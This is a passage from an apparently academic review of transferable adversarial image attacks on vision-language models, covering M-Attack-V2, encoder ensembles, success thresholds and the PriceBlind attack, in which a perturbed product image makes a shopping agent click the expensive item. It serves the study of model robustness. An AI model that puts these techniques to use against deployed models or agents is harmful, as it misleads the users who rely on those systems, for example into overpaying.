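With a single encoder and no variation of the input, GDA reached only 16.6% on GPT-4o and 12.4% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The extra encoders and varied inputs were added at the same time, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. The newer GPT-5.4 was no harder to fool than GPT-4o.

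This table includes no end-to-end attack. Images made on three whole VLMs with equally varied inputs might also have transferred much better than images made on BLIP-2 alone, so the high success rates are not evidence that encoders are the better surrogates.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the most recent victim models in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. Their targeted attack, M-Attack-V2, tries to make the model describe a second picture chosen by the attacker. They made the images on four CLIP encoders with a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice that of Zhang and colleagues. GPT-6.1 Sol scored how well each reply matched the target, and a score of at least 0.3 counted as success.

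On 100 image pairs, the attack succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. On 1,000 pairs, it succeeded 53% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol. With the perturbation limited to 8/255, the rates for these two models on the 100 pairs were 44% and 51%, and at 4/255 neither rate exceeded 20%.

Success rates are much lower under a stricter measure, which requires the reply to contain every keyword that people chose for the target picture. At 16/255, they were 20% on GPT-6 Astra, 16% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The threshold may matter as much in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), which reports results for a required score of 0.8. At that threshold, three older attacks succeeded at most 5.4% of the time on six commercial models, including GPT-5.4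 and Claude 4.7. One of them, AnyAttack, never exceeded 0.1% on those six models, but it succeeded between 19% and 31% of the time on the three models above when Zhao, Li and colleagues required a score of only 0.3. The attacked models also differ, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap.

### Why a single encoder is often not enough

These successes do not mean that every encoder makes a good surrogate. Zhao, Li and colleagues also ran the 2023 attack by Zhao, Pang and colleagues, which uses one CLIP encoder to match the adversarial image's features to those of a target picture. It succeeded at most 3% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

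Adding encoders does not guarantee success either. Another method, SGHA-Attack, did no better on these three models when the team averaged it over three CLIP encoders. That result may understate the method, because the team had to use a substitute for the reference images it needs, which its developers had not released. However, *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports a smaller improvement from its method with one CLIP encoder than with three different ones. An ensemble and a good search seem to make each other more effective.

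Part of the difficulty is that a vision transformer divides every image along a fixed grid, so even a small shift changes the content of each patch. M-Attack, the predecessor of M-Attack-V2, compares a random crop of the altered image with a random crop of the target at each step. Zhao, Li and colleagues found that two crops could share well over half their pixels and still give nearly perpendicular gradients.

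They describe the gradient from one crop as the sum of a part $\mu$ that all crops share and a part $\xi$ that is peculiar to the crop. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single crop's gradient and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between the peculiar parts, the average over $n$ crops satisfies

$$
\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}(\mu+\xi_k)\Big)\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2 .
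$$

If the peculiar parts are unrelated, $\bar\rho$ is zero and the variance falls to $\sigma^2/n$, while $\mu$ is unchanged. Averaging therefore makes the search follow changes that work for many views of the picture. Removing the averaging from M-Attack-V2 lowered its success rate from 68% to 57% on GPT-6 Astra and from 58% to 44% on the smaller GPT-6 Luna.

This is overfitting to an encoder, with no language model involved. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) likewise attributes the limits of current targeted attacks partly to features specific to the surrogate. An end-to-end gradient also passes through a vision encoder, so it should contain the same noise and might benefit from the same averaging. Comparing M-Attack-V2 with a plain end-to-end attack would confuse improvements from the search method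 with the effect of using an encoder as the surrogate.

The choice of encoder still matters. Zhao, Li and colleagues tested older commercial models with adversarial images made on pairs of CLIP encoders, where both encoders in a pair had the same patch size. On Claude 3.7, images from the 32-pixel pair succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 16% for the 16-pixel pair and 6% for the 14-pixel pair. On GPT-4o the order was reversed, with 79% for the 32-pixel pair and at least 94% for the other two. Patch size may not be the only cause, because the encoders also differ in size and other ways. But the result shows why an attacker who doesn't know the victim's encoder benefits from a varied ensemble.

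### Ensembles that include whole models

Some recent ensembles also contain a VLM. Zhao, Li and colleagues added the small open VLM InternVL3-1B and the encoder DINOv2 to their four CLIP encoders. They also tried adding the same two models to only three CLIP encoders. The table gives the success rates of M-Attack-V2 in percent at 16/255.

| Surrogates | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Grok 4.7 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
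|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four CLIP encoders | 60 | 61 | 76 | 97 | 98 | 95 |
| Four CLIP encoders, InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 | 73 | 75 | 83 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Three CLIP encoders, InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 | 74 | 62 | 81 | 98 | 100 | 99 |

When all four CLIP encoders were kept, the additions raised success on the three GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 points. Success on the other models had little room to rise. This may mean that a whole VLM adds something that encoders lack.

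There are several reasons to doubt that reading. The attack matches features and has no loss on the VLM's text output, so it is not an end-to-end attack. Zhao, Li and colleagues do not specify which parts of InternVL3-1B the gradient passes through, and it may pass through only the vision encoder. They added DINOv2 at the same time as InternVL3-1B, so either model could have caused the gain.

The gain is also uncertain. In other experiments with the same four CLIP encoders and apparently the same settings, the success rate reached 69% on both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol and ranged from 58% to 76% on GPT-6 Luna. The larger ensemble beats the best of these results by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

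*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) introduces *PriceBlind*, an attack on shopping agents that uses an ensemble whose gradient does pass through language models. The agent receives a screenshot of an expensive item and a cheap one, with instructions to buy the cheap one. The attacker alters the picture of the expensive item, within a perturbation limit of 8/255, so that the agent clicks on it.

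The loss has two parts:

$$
\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{features}}.
$$

The first part makes the surrogate VLMs more likely to output the position of the expensive item, and its gradient passes through the language model, the projector and the encoder. The second part, whose gradient passes only through the encoder, moves the altered picture's features towards the average features of cheap products and away from those of the original. *PriceBlind* therefore combines an end-to-end attack with an encoder-only one.

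Qian and Kang tested it on 200 scenarios. The table gives their rounded success rates in percent.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Made on Qwen-VL | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| Made on Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6 | 41 | 39 | 35 |
| Visible fake pop-up | 22 | 20 | 18 |

Adding a second VLM, LLaVA-1.6, as a surrogate made the attack three to four times as successful, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreaks did not transfer even when made on an ensemble of eight VLMs. But LLaVA-1.6 has its own encoder as well as its own language model and projector, so the improvement may come from the more varied encoders, as in a CLIP ensemble.

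Qian and Kang tested the action loss and the feature loss separately only on a shopping agent built on one of the surrogates. The attack succeeded 45% of the time with the action loss alone, 39% with the feature loss alone, and 82% with both. Both losses clearly help on a known model, but without the same test on GPT-4o, Gemini or Claude, it is unclear whether the language model's gradient helped the images transfer or whether the transfer came mostly from the feature loss.

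The task was also easier than most targeted attacks because the attacker knew the layout of the screen and the agent had only two items to choose from. If the agent could no longer tell which item was cheaper and guessed, it would click on the expensive one half the time. The 41% rate on GPT-4o could therefore come from confusion alone, even if the altered picture never made the expensive item look cheap.
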